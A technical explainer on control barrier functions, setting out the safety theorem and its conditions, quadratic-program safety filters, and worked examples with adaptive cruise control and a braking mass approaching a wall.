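# What a control barrier function safety guarantee does and does not establish

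## The theorem, its terms and its conditions

A control barrier function is a tool from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to steer machines and processes. It replaces the question of whether a machine will ever enter a dangerous state with an inequality that a computer can check and enforce from moment to moment. If the inequality always holds, a theorem guarantees that the machine never leaves a chosen set of safe states. Engineers have applied the method to adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, walking robots, quadrotors and groups of mobile robots.

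In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo worked out when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a set, which is roughly when the velocity at the boundary never points outwards. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced "barrier certificates" to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. Both results concern systems that run by themselves. In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada introduced control barrier functions in the form now used, for systems whose commands still have to be chosen. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory that grew from this work. Its main theorem has a short proof and several conditions, and a machine can violate any of them while its controller appears to work correctly.

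### A point on a line

The smallest useful example has one number in it. A point sits on a line at position x, in metres, and must keep x ≥ 0; there is a wall at zero. The controller sets the velocity directly, so dx/dt = u. Here x is the state and u is the input. The general model is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where x may be a long list of numbers (positions, speeds, temperatures) and u a list of commands. The term f(x) describes how the state moves when all commands are zero, and g(x) describes how the commands push on it. For the point, f = 0 and g = 1. The commands that the actuators can actually deliver form the set U of admissible inputs. For the moment U is every real number, so the point can move as fast as it likes.

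A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the safe set C consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For the point, h(x) = x will do: C is the half-line from zero upwards, and its boundary is the single position x = 0. The set C is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. (The last seven words look like padding. They are not, as an example below shows.)

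The strictest rule forbids h from ever decreasing, by requiring dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. This keeps the point off the wall, but it also stops the point from moving towards the wall even from a kilometre away, because h can never return to a lower value. Early definitions of a control barrier function amounted to this rule, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. At the other extreme, Nagumo's condition restricts dh/dt only where h = 0. A controller built on that alone could run at full speed up to the wall and then stop abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that boundary rules of this kind produce discontinuous control laws, which lead to chattering, a rapid switching back and forth.

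The modern condition lies between these two:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an extended class-K function (class-K for short), meaning that it is continuous and strictly increasing, accepts negative arguments, and satisfies α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where α(h) is large, but not at all on the boundary, where α(h) = 0. For the point, the condition is u ≥ −α(x). If α(r) = γr with γ = 0.5 per second, the point may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and not at all at the wall.

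### The theorem and its short proof

By the chain rule, dh/dt equals ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where the gradient ∇h is the vector of slopes of h in each direction of the state. A continuously differentiable function h is a control barrier function on a domain D containing C if there is a class-K function α such that, at every state x in D, some admissible input u satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

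This is the barrier condition. A function that only describes the desired safe states is a candidate barrier. It becomes a valid barrier when someone proves that it satisfies the condition under the real input limits. K(x) denotes the set of admissible inputs that satisfy the inequality at x.

The main theorem of the 2019 survey assumes that f and g are locally Lipschitz (a smoothness requirement explained below), that h is a control barrier function on D, and that the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary of C. Under these assumptions, every Lipschitz continuous controller that takes its command from K(x) at each state x makes C forward invariant. It also makes C asymptotically stable in D, so a state that starts in D but outside C converges to C.

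With α(r) = γr the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the controller keeps dh/dt ≥ −γh along the trajectory. Multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(γt) h] = e^(γt) (dh/dt + γh) ≥ 0

So e^(γt)h never decreases, and never drops below its starting value h(0). Divide by e^(γt) and the result is

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

If h(0) is positive, the right-hand side stays positive for all time. With h(0) = 4 and γ = 0.5 per second, h is at least 4e^(−1) ≈ 1.47 after 2 seconds and at least 0.027 after 10. The lower bound decreases towards zero but never reaches it. The bound is tight, since h equals it exactly for a point that always approaches at the highest speed allowed, u = −0.5x.

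For a curved α, the same idea works by comparing h with the solution w of the one-dimensional equation dw/dt = −α(w), starting from w(0) = h(0). Under mild conditions on α, h never falls below w, and w never falls below zero. The 2019 theorem uses Nagumo's theorem instead. At the boundary h = 0, so the barrier condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0, and Nagumo's theorem then implies that the state stays in the safe set.

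The calculation with e^(γt) did not use the gradient of h, and it assumed that there was a single trajectory to follow. The theorem still needs its two remaining conditions, the non-zero gradient and the Lipschitz controller, and is false if either is dropped.

### Where the inequality holds and the state still leaves

Suppose the state moves at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, with no control input. Let the safe set be x ≤ 0, described by h(x) = −x³, which is zero or positive exactly when x ≤ 0. Take α(r) = 3r^(2/3) for r ≥ 0, which is a class-K function. Then dh/dt = −3x² and α(h) = 3(−x³)^(2/3) = 3x², so the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) holds with equality at every x ≤ 0. At x = −2, h = 8 and falls at a rate of 12, and α(8) = 12.

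Yet a state that starts at −2 reaches the boundary after 2 seconds and is at x = 1, outside the set, one second later. The barrier condition requires dh/dt ≥ 0 at the boundary, and it holds because dh/dt is zero there. The state has not slowed down at that point, but dh/dt is still zero because the gradient of h, −3x², vanishes at x = 0.

The function h(x) = −x describes the same set, but its slope is −1 everywhere, so dh/dt = −1 at the boundary. The condition requires dh/dt to be at least 0 there, whichever class-K function is chosen. The set is therefore not safe for this system, although the cubic made it appear safe.

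*Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, analyses the mirror image of this example, with dx/dt = −1 and h = x³, and notes that it already appears in Prajna and Jadbabaie's 2004 paper. Even so, the 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues states its invariance result without the gradient condition. The 2019 survey adds the condition, noting that the earlier proof relied on Nagumo's theorem and therefore required it.

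The Lipschitz condition rules out a different failure, in which the differential equation has several solutions from the same starting state and some of them leave the safe set. A controller is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that moving the state by some distance changes the command by at most L times that distance. It is locally Lipschitz if such a constant exists near each state. This excludes jumps and infinitely steep slopes. The failure occurs in the earlier example of a point with dx/dt = u and h = x if the controller is u = 0 for x ≥ 0 and u = −2√(−x) for x < 0. The gradient of h is 1, and the barrier condition holds at every x ≥ 0. If the point starts at x = 0, one solution is that it stays there. Another is x(t) = −t², whose velocity −2t equals −2√(t²), and this solution leaves the safe set immediately. The equation does not determine which one occurs. With a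 Lipschitz controller there is only one solution, and the theorem applies to it.

Both examples satisfy the inequality on C and break it just outside, where a class-K function requires h to rise and h in fact falls. That suggests another repair, and Konda and colleagues carry it out. They prove that if the inequality holds on an open domain around C, and not only on C, the gradient condition becomes unnecessary and a merely continuous controller suffices. The price is that the set must now draw in nearby states from outside, which some invariant sets do not do. Under dx/dt = x the half-line x ≥ 0 is invariant, but a state just below zero runs away from it, so no class-K function works on both sides of the boundary with h = x. (Konda and colleagues cover this case with a wider family of comparison functions.)

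The theorem guarantees safety only "for as long as the trajectory exists", which may be a finite time. Suppose the point uses the controller u = 1 + x², which is locally Lipschitz and always pushes away from the wall, so it satisfies the barrier condition with any α. Starting from x = 0, the solution is x(t) = tan t, which runs off to infinity as t approaches π/2, about 1.57 seconds. The point never leaves the safe set, but the guarantee does not extend past 1.57 seconds because the solution does not exist beyond that time. Ames and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that commands that meet the barrier condition need not give solutions that last for all time. This problem disappears when C is compact (closed and bounded), because a trajectory that cannot leave a compact set cannot run off to infinity.

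### From the theorem to a safety filter

The theorem certifies a whole family of controllers, and the freedom to choose among them makes the method practical. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter as a separate module, the last one before the machine, that checks each command and overrides it as little as possible when it might violate a safety constraint. A different program, the nominal controller, carries out the task, and it may be an unverified neural network.

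At each state x the filter takes the nominal command k(x) and solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Once the state is known, everything in the constraint except u is a fixed number or vector, so the constraint is linear in u even when the machine's dynamics are highly nonlinear. A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), and computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues mentioned in 2016 that QP controllers had run on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars at 200 to 1,000 updates a second.

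With one constraint and no input limits there is even an explicit formula. If the nominal command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise let s be the amount by which the command falls short and let b = ∇h(x)·g(x), the sensitivity of dh/dt to the command. The filter then adds s·b/‖b‖², the smallest correction that closes the gap. (With several commands b is a vector, and the correction points along it.) For the point on the line all this collapses to

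u = max(k(x), −γx)

Suppose the nominal controller always commands −3 metres per second, towards the wall. With γ = 0.5 per second and a start at 4 metres, the filter intervenes immediately, cutting the speed to 2 metres per second and then reducing it further. With γ = 2 per second, it lets the command through until the point is 1.5 metres from the wall, which takes 0.83 seconds, and then begins to brake. After 2 seconds the point is about 0.15 metres from the wall, compared with 1.47 metres for γ = 0.5. Both versions satisfy the theorem. Choi and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which larger values of γ make the constraint less restrictive but more myopic, and smaller values make it more cautious. In this toy model late braking does no harm because the velocity can change instantly, which is not true of a vehicle with mass.

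The theorem also requires the filtered controller to be Lipschitz, and solving an optimization problem at every state does not automatically produce such a controller. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) prove that when the nominal command is zero, the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz if f, g, α and the gradient of h are, the inputs are unlimited, and b is never zero on the domain. The controller's formula divides by ‖b‖², so the correction can grow without bound as the command's effect on h vanishes. With input limits, Konda and colleagues prove that the controller is continuous if the nominal controller is continuous, the admissible commands are bounded, and at every state some command strictly satisfies all the constraints. A valid barrier alone is not enough, since Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse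 Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, cite a case in which one exists but the smallest command that satisfies the condition is unbounded.

### What "safe" means here

The technical sense of "safe" comes from computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977 in work on program correctness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later formalized the distinction. A violation of a safety property happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone afterwards. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen. Forward invariance is a safety property, and reaching a goal is a liveness property. The 2019 survey also treats settling at a target state as a liveness property.

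The theorem guarantees only forward invariance. A point that stays at x = 4 forever satisfies this guarantee, and so does a robot that stalls in front of an obstacle and never reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this kind of failure.

The guarantee also does not cover any part of the state that h does not depend on. For example, suppose a room's temperature x, in degrees above the surroundings, obeys dx/dt = −x + u, where u is the heater input, and a second state z records the energy used, so dz/dt = u. The room must stay at least one degree above the surroundings, so h = x − 1. If the nominal controller leaves the heater off, x decays to zero and z stays constant, so both remain bounded. With the filter added and γ = 1 per second, the barrier condition is −x + u ≥ −(x − 1), which simplifies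 to u ≥ 1, so the heater runs at 1 indefinitely and z grows without bound. This is harmless if z is an electricity meter reading, but if z is the charge drawn from a battery, the filter has caused a failure. Choi and colleagues show more generally that a filter can keep its constraint while causing other states to diverge that would have stayed bounded without it, and they derive extra conditions on h that prevent this.

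### The converse, and how to find h

The theorem shows that a set with a control barrier function can be kept safe. A converse holds for compact sets, and without one, a failed search for a barrier would mean little. Let C be compact, with h ≥ 0 exactly on C and a non-zero gradient on the boundary. If some Lipschitz controller makes C forward invariant, then h is itself a control barrier function on C.

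The proof, which Ames and colleagues gave in 2016 for systems without inputs, constructs α directly. For each r ≥ 0, let m(r) be the fastest rate at which h falls anywhere in the band 0 ≤ h ≤ r under the safe controller. The band is closed and bounded and dh/dt is continuous, so m(r) is finite. It never decreases as r grows, because the band widens. At r = 0 it is zero or negative, because a trajectory on the boundary of an invariant set cannot be heading out of the set. Any class-K function that is at least as large as m works as α.

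Without compactness, the argument fails because the bound it needs may not be finite. Mestres and Cortés give the example dx/dt = xy + 1 and dy/dt = −y + u, with the safe set x ≥ 0. At x = 0, dx/dt is 1 whatever the command, so the set is safe. But if h = x, then dh/dt = y + 1 at x = 1, which is −99 at y = −100 and −999 at y = −1000. No finite α(1) is large enough for every y, so h = x is not a barrier. The function xe^y describes the same set, and with u = 0 its rate of change is e^y, which is always positive, so it is a valid barrier. The failure of one function on an unbounded set therefore doesn't show that the set is unsafe or has no barrier. Mestres and Cortés also prove that a barrier exists for many unbounded sets, including when the system, the function describing the set and a safe controller are all polynomial.

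None of this helps much with finding h. The converse requires a set already known to be invariant under an existing controller. An engineer usually starts with only a list of forbidden states, and there may be no controller that can avoid them from every allowed starting state. The engineer must then find a smaller set within the allowed one and a function that describes it. Mestres and Cortés call the construction of barriers "often challenging".

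The 2019 survey describes two ways to construct h. The first fixes an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest safety margin the machine would ever have if it began the manoeuvre at x. This h is valid under some technical conditions, but when it has no closed formula, computing it and its gradient by simulation becomes hard as the number of state variables grows. The second applies to polynomial models. It searches over polynomials h of a fixed degree and proves the required inequalities by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. Because the unknowns multiply one another, the usual procedure holds some of them fixed while it solves for the rest, then swaps. The resulting safe set may be much smaller than the largest set that some controller could keep safe.

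### The conditions

For an actual machine, the guarantee rests on six conditions.

1. The set. The guarantee concerns C, the states where one given function h is zero or positive, and the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary of C. A danger that h does not measure lies outside it.
2. The start. The initial state lies in C. From outside, the most the theorem offers is a drift back towards C, and that only if the barrier condition also holds on the region in between.
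3. The model. The equation dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, with f and g locally Lipschitz, describes the machine exactly, and the controller knows the state x exactly.
4. A valid barrier under the input limits. For some class-K function α, at every state of the domain, at least one command that the actuators can really deliver satisfies the barrier condition.
5. A well-behaved controller, applied at every instant. The controller is Lipschitz continuous, and the command that reaches the machine satisfies the barrier condition continuously in time.
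6. The time for which solutions exist. The guarantee lasts as long as the trajectory does, which means for ever if C is compact and otherwise needs an argument of its own.

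## Cruise control with limited brakes: what the guarantee covers

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows the car when a slower one appears ahead. Ames and colleagues used it as the main example in their 2016 paper, and later papers have often reused their car model. The example shows how an obvious barrier can be valid if braking is unlimited but invalid for a car with real brakes.

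### The car and the headway rule

The model has two point masses on a straight road. Its state consists of the speed v_f of the controlled car (the follower), the speed v_l of the car ahead (the lead car) and the distance D between them:

dv_f/dt = (u − F_r)/M, dv_l/dt = a_L, dD/dt = v_l − v_f

The input u is the force at the follower's wheels, M is the follower's mass of 1,650 kg, and F_r is drag, which is 171 newtons at 18 metres per second. The follower does not control the lead car's acceleration a_L.

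The safety rule is the driver's rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. In metres and seconds this becomes D ≥ 1.8v_f, a headway of 1.8 seconds, so the candidate barrier is

h = D − 1.8v_f

Write a for the follower's acceleration. Then dh/dt = v_l − v_f − 1.8a, and the barrier condition puts a ceiling on a:

a ≤ (v_l − v_f + α(h))/1.8

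If the wheels can deliver any force, some command always satisfies this condition, so h is a valid barrier. Ames and colleagues, however, limit the wheel force to a quarter of the car's weight in either direction, which is 4,047 newtons, or 2.45 m/s² of braking. They chose this limit for the driver's comfort, and the brakes can deliver much more force.

Their simulations start with the follower at 18 m/s, the lead car at 10 m/s and 150 metres between them. Suppose the gap has closed to 32.4 metres at those same speeds, so that h = 0. The condition then requires a ≤ −8/1.8, which is 4.4 m/s² of braking, or 0.45 g, but the car is limited to 0.25 g. Changing the class-K function does not help, because α(0) is zero for all of them. Even if the follower brakes at its limit and the lead car holds its speed, h falls to a minimum of −2.6 metres about a second and a half later. (This figure and those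 below ignore drag, which would add to the braking, unless they mention it.) The cars do not collide, but the follower has left the set it was supposed to stay in, so with these brakes h is only a candidate control barrier function, not a valid one.

### A barrier that allows for the braking distance

The fix is to brake earlier, and the barrier has to encode how much earlier. Ames and colleagues consider the worst case, in which both cars brake as hard as they can, and define the new barrier as the smallest value that D − 1.8v_f takes during this manoeuvre. This is an early example of the evasive-manoeuvre construction in the 2019 survey.

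The result depends on how hard the lead car can brake, and the 2016 paper lists no value for that. Take it to be 0.25 g as well, and write b = 2.45 m/s² for both cars. If the follower is faster than the lead car by less than 1.8b = 4.4 m/s, the plain barrier is good enough. Above that difference their formula simplifies to

h_F = D + v_l²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b) − 1.62b

A car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop from speed v, so the follower needs 66.1 metres from 18 m/s and the lead car needs 20.4 metres from 10 m/s. The last term, 3.97 metres, is the gap left between the cars once both have stopped. At this pair of speeds, the new rule therefore requires D ≥ 66.1 − 20.4 + 3.97 = 49.6 metres, compared with 32.4 metres under the plain rule. At the simulation's starting distance of 150 metres, h_F is about 100 metres.

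Full braking satisfies the barrier condition at every state of the set h_F ≥ 0. To see this, set dv_f/dt = −b and differentiate:

dh_F/dt = (v_l − v_f) + v_l·a_L/b + v_f = v_l(1 + a_L/b)

The follower's speed cancels, and the remaining expression is at least zero as long as the lead car does not reverse (v_l ≥ 0) or brake harder than b. Where the plain barrier applies, full braking gives dh/dt = v_l − v_f + 1.8b, which is also at least zero. So full braking can always keep h from falling, and any class-K function works.

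h_F has a kink at v_f = v_l + 1.8b, where its formula changes. With the lead car at 10 m/s, the extra gap needed for each additional metre per second of following speed jumps there from 1.8 m to 5.9 m. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable h, so as stated it does not apply at the kink, and the filtered command may jump there. Ames and colleagues call their barriers piecewise and refer to a separate work for the details. They also remark that continuity of the QP is not assured once input limits are added.

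This barrier is called optimal because, without drag, it describes the largest set of states within which the brakes can keep the car. A simpler "conservative" barrier keeps the full initial headway of 1.8v_f in reserve throughout the manoeuvre. With the following car at 18 m/s and the lead car at 10 m/s, it requires a gap of 78.1 metres. Full braking raises the conservative barrier's value by at least 4.4 metres per second even in the worst case, while the optimal barrier's value may only stay constant. In the simulations, the car kept the 1.8-second headway and stayed within the force limit with either barrier, and it followed more closely with the optimal one.

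### What the proof assumes about the lead car

The formula includes the lead car's hardest braking as a constant, which an engineer has to choose. Suppose the engineer chose 0.25 g, and the follower is at the edge of the safe set, 49.6 metres behind the lead car and travelling at 18 m/s while the lead car travels at 10 m/s. If the lead car then makes an emergency stop at 0.8 g, it stops in 6.4 metres. The follower has 56 metres in which to stop but needs 66, so even braking at its permitted limit the whole way, it hits the lead car at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). A barrier built for 0.8 g would have required a gap of 63.7 metres. The collision does not contradict the theorem, because the lead car braked harder than the model allows. The follower was also held to a comfort limit, although its brakes could have stopped it sooner.

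Bounding the other driver's behaviour in this way is normal. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) also assumes the worst behaviour within given bounds, because the controlled car has no control over the cars ahead. Choosing the bounds still requires a judgement about traffic, and wide bounds make the car keep a larger gap on every trip.

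The derivation also assumes no reaction delay. It needs the lead car's acceleration a_L, which appears in dh_F/dt, so the filter must either measure a_L instantly or always assume its worst value. With the follower on the boundary again and the lead car holding 10 m/s, the barrier condition has the follower braking at 1.1 m/s². If the lead car then brakes at b and the follower keeps its old command, h_F falls at 10 metres per second. After 0.4 seconds, this has used up the 3.97 metres that would have remained between the cars at standstill. With any longer delay, the cars will collide even if both then brake identically.

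### Keeping the set speed is a soft goal

The driver also wants to go at a chosen speed, 22 m/s in the paper. Ames and colleagues express this with a control Lyapunov function, a function that is zero at the goal and that the controller tries to drive down to zero. Here it is V = (v_f − 22)². The program that computes the wheel force then has these constraints:

- dV/dt ≤ −10V + δ, for the speed
- the barrier condition
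- the force limits

The extra variable δ is a slack variable that can take any value. The program minimizes the square of the acceleration plus a penalty of 100δ². The barrier condition and the force limits have no slack, so if they and the speed goal cannot all hold with δ = 0, the program relaxes the speed goal.

In the simulation, the speed constraint is relaxed immediately, before the lead car has any effect. At 18 m/s, V is 16, and with δ = 0 the speed constraint would require an acceleration of 20 m/s², about 2 g. Without force limits, the program commands very nearly that acceleration, which fits the paper's finding that its first controller broke the comfort limits. With the limits, the car accelerates at no more than 2.45 m/s² and δ must be at least 140. Later, behind the slower car, the speed constraint requires acceleration while the barrier condition requires braking, and the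 car settles at the lead car's speed. It would stay at that speed indefinitely, and the guarantee would still hold.

The slack variable keeps the program solvable when the speed constraint conflicts with the barrier.

### What is proved, and what the set leaves out

For the model above, the proof establishes that D ≥ 1.8v_f for as long as the trajectory exists, provided that the lead car never brakes harder than assumed, the follower starts with h_F ≥ 0, and the controller satisfies the theorem's conditions.

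That is close to, but not the same as, "no collision with the car ahead". At standstill the rule only requires D ≥ 0. This is tolerable if D is the bumper-to-bumper range from a radar, but if D is the distance between the centres of the two cars, the 3.97 metres left at the end of the worst-case stop is less than the length of many cars. *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (Chen, Cassandras and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed distance to the rule to account for vehicle length, but sets it to zero in its roundabout simulations. The rule also assumes that v_f is not negative. In the equations, braking for too long makes the car drive backwards, and D ≥ 1.8v_f then allows a negative gap. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) treats non-negative speed as a property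 to prove, along with the absence of collisions.

The guarantee does not cover the car behind, because no part of the state describes it and the barrier has the same value whether that car is there or not. Suppose it is 20 metres back, also travelling at 18 m/s, when the filter orders full braking. If its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, it needs 27 metres more than the follower to stop, so it hits the follower. An engineer could add its distance and speed to the state and write a second barrier, but there may then be states in which one barrier requires hard braking and the other forbids it. The proof also does not limit what happens further down a line of cars. Engineers call a line string stable if a disturbance at the front does not grow as it passes back from car to car. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller* proves string stability separately,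 with conditions on the controller's gains.

The guarantee covers passenger comfort only in part. Comfort is not part of the safe set, but the input constraint keeps braking within a comfort limit of 0.25 g. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) handles comfort in the same way, with the same 1.8-second headway. The limit does not restrict how abruptly the force changes, which passengers also feel.

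Designers can add further barriers for speed limits and lanes. *Barrier Function Overrides* combines them with "and" and "or", so that the car must obey the speed limit, stay on the road, and keep a safe distance from the lead car in its lane, or from the lead cars in both lanes while it changes lanes. Each added barrier extends the guarantee, which covers only the requirements someone thought to include.

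### A car cuts in

So far the follower has started inside the set. On a motorway, another car can suddenly put it outside by moving into the gap, even when the controller is working correctly. The distance D to the car ahead then jumps to a smaller value. The differential equation does not describe jumps, so the theorem has to be applied again with the state after the jump as the initial state.

Say the follower is doing 18 m/s and a car moves in 22.4 metres ahead at the same speed. The headway rule requires 32.4 metres, so h = −10. Take α(h) = h per second. If the controller can keep dh/dt ≥ −h from here on, the calculation from the theorem's proof works for negative starting values too, and gives

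h(t) ≥ −10e^(−t)

The bound rises to −1 metre after 2.3 seconds and −0.1 metres after 4.6 seconds, but never reaches zero. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery only in the limit, and the car still breaks the headway rule while it recovers.

Several accounts put this more strongly. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues says that if noise or model error pushes the state out of the set, the controller will drive it back. *Constrained Control of PDE Traffic Flow via Spatial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) says that asymptotic stability "ensures return". A particular controller may well return the state in finite time, but the inequality with a Lipschitz α guarantees only that the state approaches the set. The 2016 paper proves asymptotic stability when solutions exist for all time or the set is compact, and the headway set is not compact because D can be arbitrarily large. The paper's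 main simulations also use a reciprocal barrier such as 1/h, which is defined only inside the set.

Even a slow approach to the set requires the brakes to satisfy the inequality outside it, and here they cannot. At h = −10 the inequality requires h to rise at 10 metres per second. With both cars at the same speed, full braking raises it at only 1.8 × 2.45 = 4.4 metres per second (4.6 with drag), so the program has no solution and the 2.3-second bound does not apply. The brakes can satisfy the inequality with a gentler function, α(h) = 0.44h, if the other car holds its speed. The bound then reaches −1 metre after 5.2 seconds.

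Yet braking at the limit restores the full headway in 1.6 seconds, before either bound reaches −1. The exponential law requires the fastest rise at the start, when the brakes have least effect on h, and hardly any rise near the end, when the car has slowed and the gap is opening by itself. An infeasible barrier condition therefore doesn't establish whether the car can recover.

A slower car cutting in makes things worse. If it enters at 10 m/s, still 22.4 metres ahead, h falls at first even when the follower brakes fully. If the lead car then brakes to a stop at 0.25 g, the follower cannot avoid hitting it within its own braking limit, because their stopping distances differ by 45.7 metres. The modified barrier reflects this danger (h_F is −27 metres), but it provides no guarantee against a crash when its value is negative. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller* reports the same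 limitation for its linear controller, which cannot ensure either collision avoidance or non-negative speeds from outside the invariant set.

Two papers from 2026 try to give the recovery a deadline. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) uses the same car and the same 0.25 g braking limit. The car starts at 24 m/s, 30 metres behind a car doing a steady 20 m/s, so h = −13.2. The method widens the safe set until it contains the start, then shrinks it back to the original set by the deadline. Staying inside the shrinking set is ordinary forward invariance, so the usual theorem applies, provided the brakes can raise h as fast as the set shrinks. At the start, braking and drag together can raise h by only 0.70 metres per second. Shrinking at a constant rate therefore takes at least 13.2/0.70, or 18.8 seconds, and in simulation the car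 met a deadline of 19.7 seconds. This minimum comes from the constant rate. Full braking would restore the headway in about 3 seconds, because here too the brakes gain effect on h as the car slows. Gadginmath et al. suggest matching the schedule to the available braking, and they caution that a program that is solvable now may not be solvable later.

Chen and colleagues make h follow a chosen curve that reaches zero exactly at the deadline. Starting from h = −16 with 15 seconds to recover, their controller used about 25 per cent less control effort than an earlier method that brought h back to zero before the deadline. Roundabouts motivated the work, because a car that passes from one merging zone to the next often already violates the next safety condition. In their simulations of balanced traffic, a controller with only the standard condition had no solution in such cases and braked as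 hard as possible, for an average of 0.54 time steps per car, compared with 0.16 with the new method.

Both methods keep h above a lower bound while the car recovers, but h depends on both distance and speed. A bound of −10 metres allows D to reach zero once the follower is slower than 5.6 m/s. To rule out contact during the recovery, an engineer needs another barrier for distance alone and a proof that the same brakes can satisfy it.

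## A mass approaching a wall: when the actuators are too weak for the barrier

The plain headway rule for cruise control failed because the car's brakes could not satisfy the barrier condition at the edge of the set. A mass moving in a straight line towards a wall has the same problem and almost no others, so a reader can check each step by hand. Let p be the distance to the wall in metres, v the velocity (negative when the mass approaches the wall) and u the acceleration, which the actuators limit to u_max in either direction:

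dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, |u| ≤ u_max

Engineers call this model the double integrator because integrating the input twice gives the position. The earlier point on a line was a single integrator whose input was its velocity, so it could stop instantly. The specification for the mass is p ≥ 0.

### How much room the mass needs

No controller can maintain p ≥ 0 from every starting state that satisfies it. Suppose u_max is 5 m/s² and the mass is at p = 0, moving towards the wall at 1 m/s. Full braking takes 0.2 seconds to stop it, and by then it is 0.1 metres past the wall. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) makes the same point with a mass that touches the wall while travelling at the speed of light, a state that still satisfies p ≥ 0.

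To find the set that a controller can keep, start with full braking. The mass stops after |v|/u_max seconds and covers v²/(2u_max) metres on the way, so it stops in time if p is at least that large. If p is smaller, no other command helps. The acceleration never exceeds u_max, so after t seconds the position is at most p + vt + ½u_max·t², and at t = |v|/u_max this upper bound equals p − v²/(2u_max), which is negative. For a mass moving towards the wall the true limit is therefore

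p ≥ v²/(2u_max)

With u_max = 5 m/s², the mass needs 2.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s and 10 metres from 10 m/s. When v is zero or positive, the mass is not approaching the wall, so p ≥ 0 is enough. Control theorists call the set of states that meet these conditions the viability kernel, the largest set of allowed states in which some admissible command can keep the system forever.

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give the matching barrier. Written for this wall, it is h = p − v²/(2u_max) when v is negative and h = p otherwise. For negative v,

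dh/dt = |v|(u/u_max − 1)

which is zero under full braking, and for the other states dh/dt = v, which is not negative. So the barrier condition holds on the whole safe set with any class-K function, and h is a valid barrier there. It does not extend outside. Once h is negative and the mass is still approaching, full braking holds h constant and nothing can raise it, so the drift back to the safe set that the theorem offers under stronger conditions is missing here.

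The Lipschitz condition also matters. When the mass rests against the wall (p = 0, v = 0), dh/dt is zero whatever the command, so the barrier condition allows even an acceleration into the wall. At neighbouring boundary states, where the mass is still moving slowly forward, the condition permits only full braking. A continuous controller must therefore command full braking at the wall too, and the theorem holds for it. If the nominal controller pushes towards the wall, a filter that changes the nominal command as little as possible does not command full braking there. Its command is discontinuous at that state, so the theorem does not cover it.

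### A barrier for position alone

Designers often start from the geometry and try h = p. Then dh/dt = v, which does not contain u, so no command can change whether the barrier condition v ≥ −α(p) holds at a given state.

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. For h = p it is two. The headway barrier D − 1.8v_f had relative degree one, because it contained the car's speed. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle such cases by using the barrier idea repeatedly. For the mass, define

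ψ = dp/dt + α₁p = v + α₁p

and impose the barrier condition on ψ in place of p, so that dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ. Written out, this is a condition on the command:

u ≥ −(α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂p

The gains α₁ and α₂ are positive constants here, though the method allows other class-K functions. If the condition holds, ψ stays non-negative. Then dp/dt ≥ −α₁p, which is the ordinary barrier condition for p, so p stays non-negative as well.

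The argument applies only if both p ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0 at the start. The invariant set is the intersection of these conditions, the states with p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −α₁p, which is smaller than the set p ≥ 0. A mass approaching at 5 m/s is in the invariant set only if it is at least 5/α₁ metres from the wall. The argument also assumes that the actuators can deliver whatever the condition requires, and they may not.

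Take both gains equal to 2, a limit of 5 m/s², v = −5 m/s and p = 2.5 m. Then ψ = −5 + 2 × 2.5 = 0, so the state is on the edge of the set. The condition requires

u ≥ 4 × 5 − 4 × 2.5 = 10 m/s²

which is twice what the actuators can deliver, and the quadratic program has no solution. Yet full braking stops the mass after one second and exactly 2.5 metres, just at the wall. The barrier condition has failed at a state from which the mass can still stop.

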